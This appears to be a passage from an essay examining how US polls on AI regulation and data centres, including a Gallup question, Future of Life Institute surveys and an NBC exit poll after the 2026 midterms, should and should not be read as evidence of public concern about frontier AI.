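The Gallup result is the most useful for judging the case for regulation because the question mentions a downside. People readily agree to "safety testing" when they aren't told it might delay a product or raise its price. But the question doesn't distinguish a published safety plan from a licence, and it combines safety with data security, so someone who only wants companies to protect medical records could choose the same answer as someone who fears losing control of AI.

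The Future of Life Institute's two results also show how much support for a government power depends on how it is described. More Republicans supported blocking dangerous models than supported testing them, although a government would usually have to test a model to know whether to block it. Asking about models that "pose a national security threat" presupposes that someone has already determined that they do, which is the hardest part. The Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies both campaign on AI, which is a reason to examine their questions closely but not to ignore their results.

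These polls are little help in judging religious opinion. Kahn writes that many religious Christians distrust AI and regard it as a kind of "false god", but he gives no figures. The results for Republicans and Trump voters don't show what believers think, because many Trump voters have no religion and many devout Americans, including most Black Protestants, vote for Democrats. A bishop or pastor who claims that believers want frontier rules may be right, but would need a poll of believers on those rules to show it.

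### Why the 56% figure measures something else

After the midterms, supporters of AI regulation could cite the NBC News exit poll, in which 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Crowell & Moring cites the combined 56% as evidence of public concern about AI.

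Accounts of the poll disagree on what the issue was. The law firm writes "AI and data centers", but Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both refer to "AI data centers", which are buildings. If voters heard "AI data centers", the question had nothing to do with how companies train models, and if they heard "AI and data centers", nobody can tell which voters were thinking about AI and which about the buildings.

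The 56% can include voters who are angry only about their electricity bills. It would also include a supporter of data centres who voted to protect local construction jobs, because a factor can push a vote in either direction. It leaves out anyone who wants every frontier model audited but chose a candidate because of the cost of living.

Most voters did dislike the buildings. In the same exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community. Their reasons were mostly local. In the survey discussed in TPM, where people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. According to Reason, the main worry is instead electricity prices, but neither account puts catastrophic risk near the top.

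Distrust of AI still contributes to opposition to data centres. CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters tend to oppose data centres in their area. But the harm they have in mind could be unemployment, cheating in schools or fake videos. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and signed the Humans First letter, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for fears about jobs, livelihoods and energy prices. He didn't mention dangerous models, though as an AI safety campaigner he had good reason to if he thought voters were worried about them.

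The 3% in NBC's October poll doesn't prove that voters were indifferent, because respondents had to name a single most important issue, whereas those in the exit poll could call several issues crucial. Local ballots are better evidence that voters cared about data centres. Supporters of restrictions won all but one or two of the 41 measures, depending on the count. But a construction ban in Ohio places no obligations on a company that trains its models in Texas.

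Members of Congress may still treat the 56% as a mandate. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, and a politician who believes this has a reason to support a frontier bill even if the poll never asked about one. A better poll would ask whether the largest AI developers should have to pass an outside safety audit even if the audit delayed new models by three months, and would report the answers by religion as well as party.
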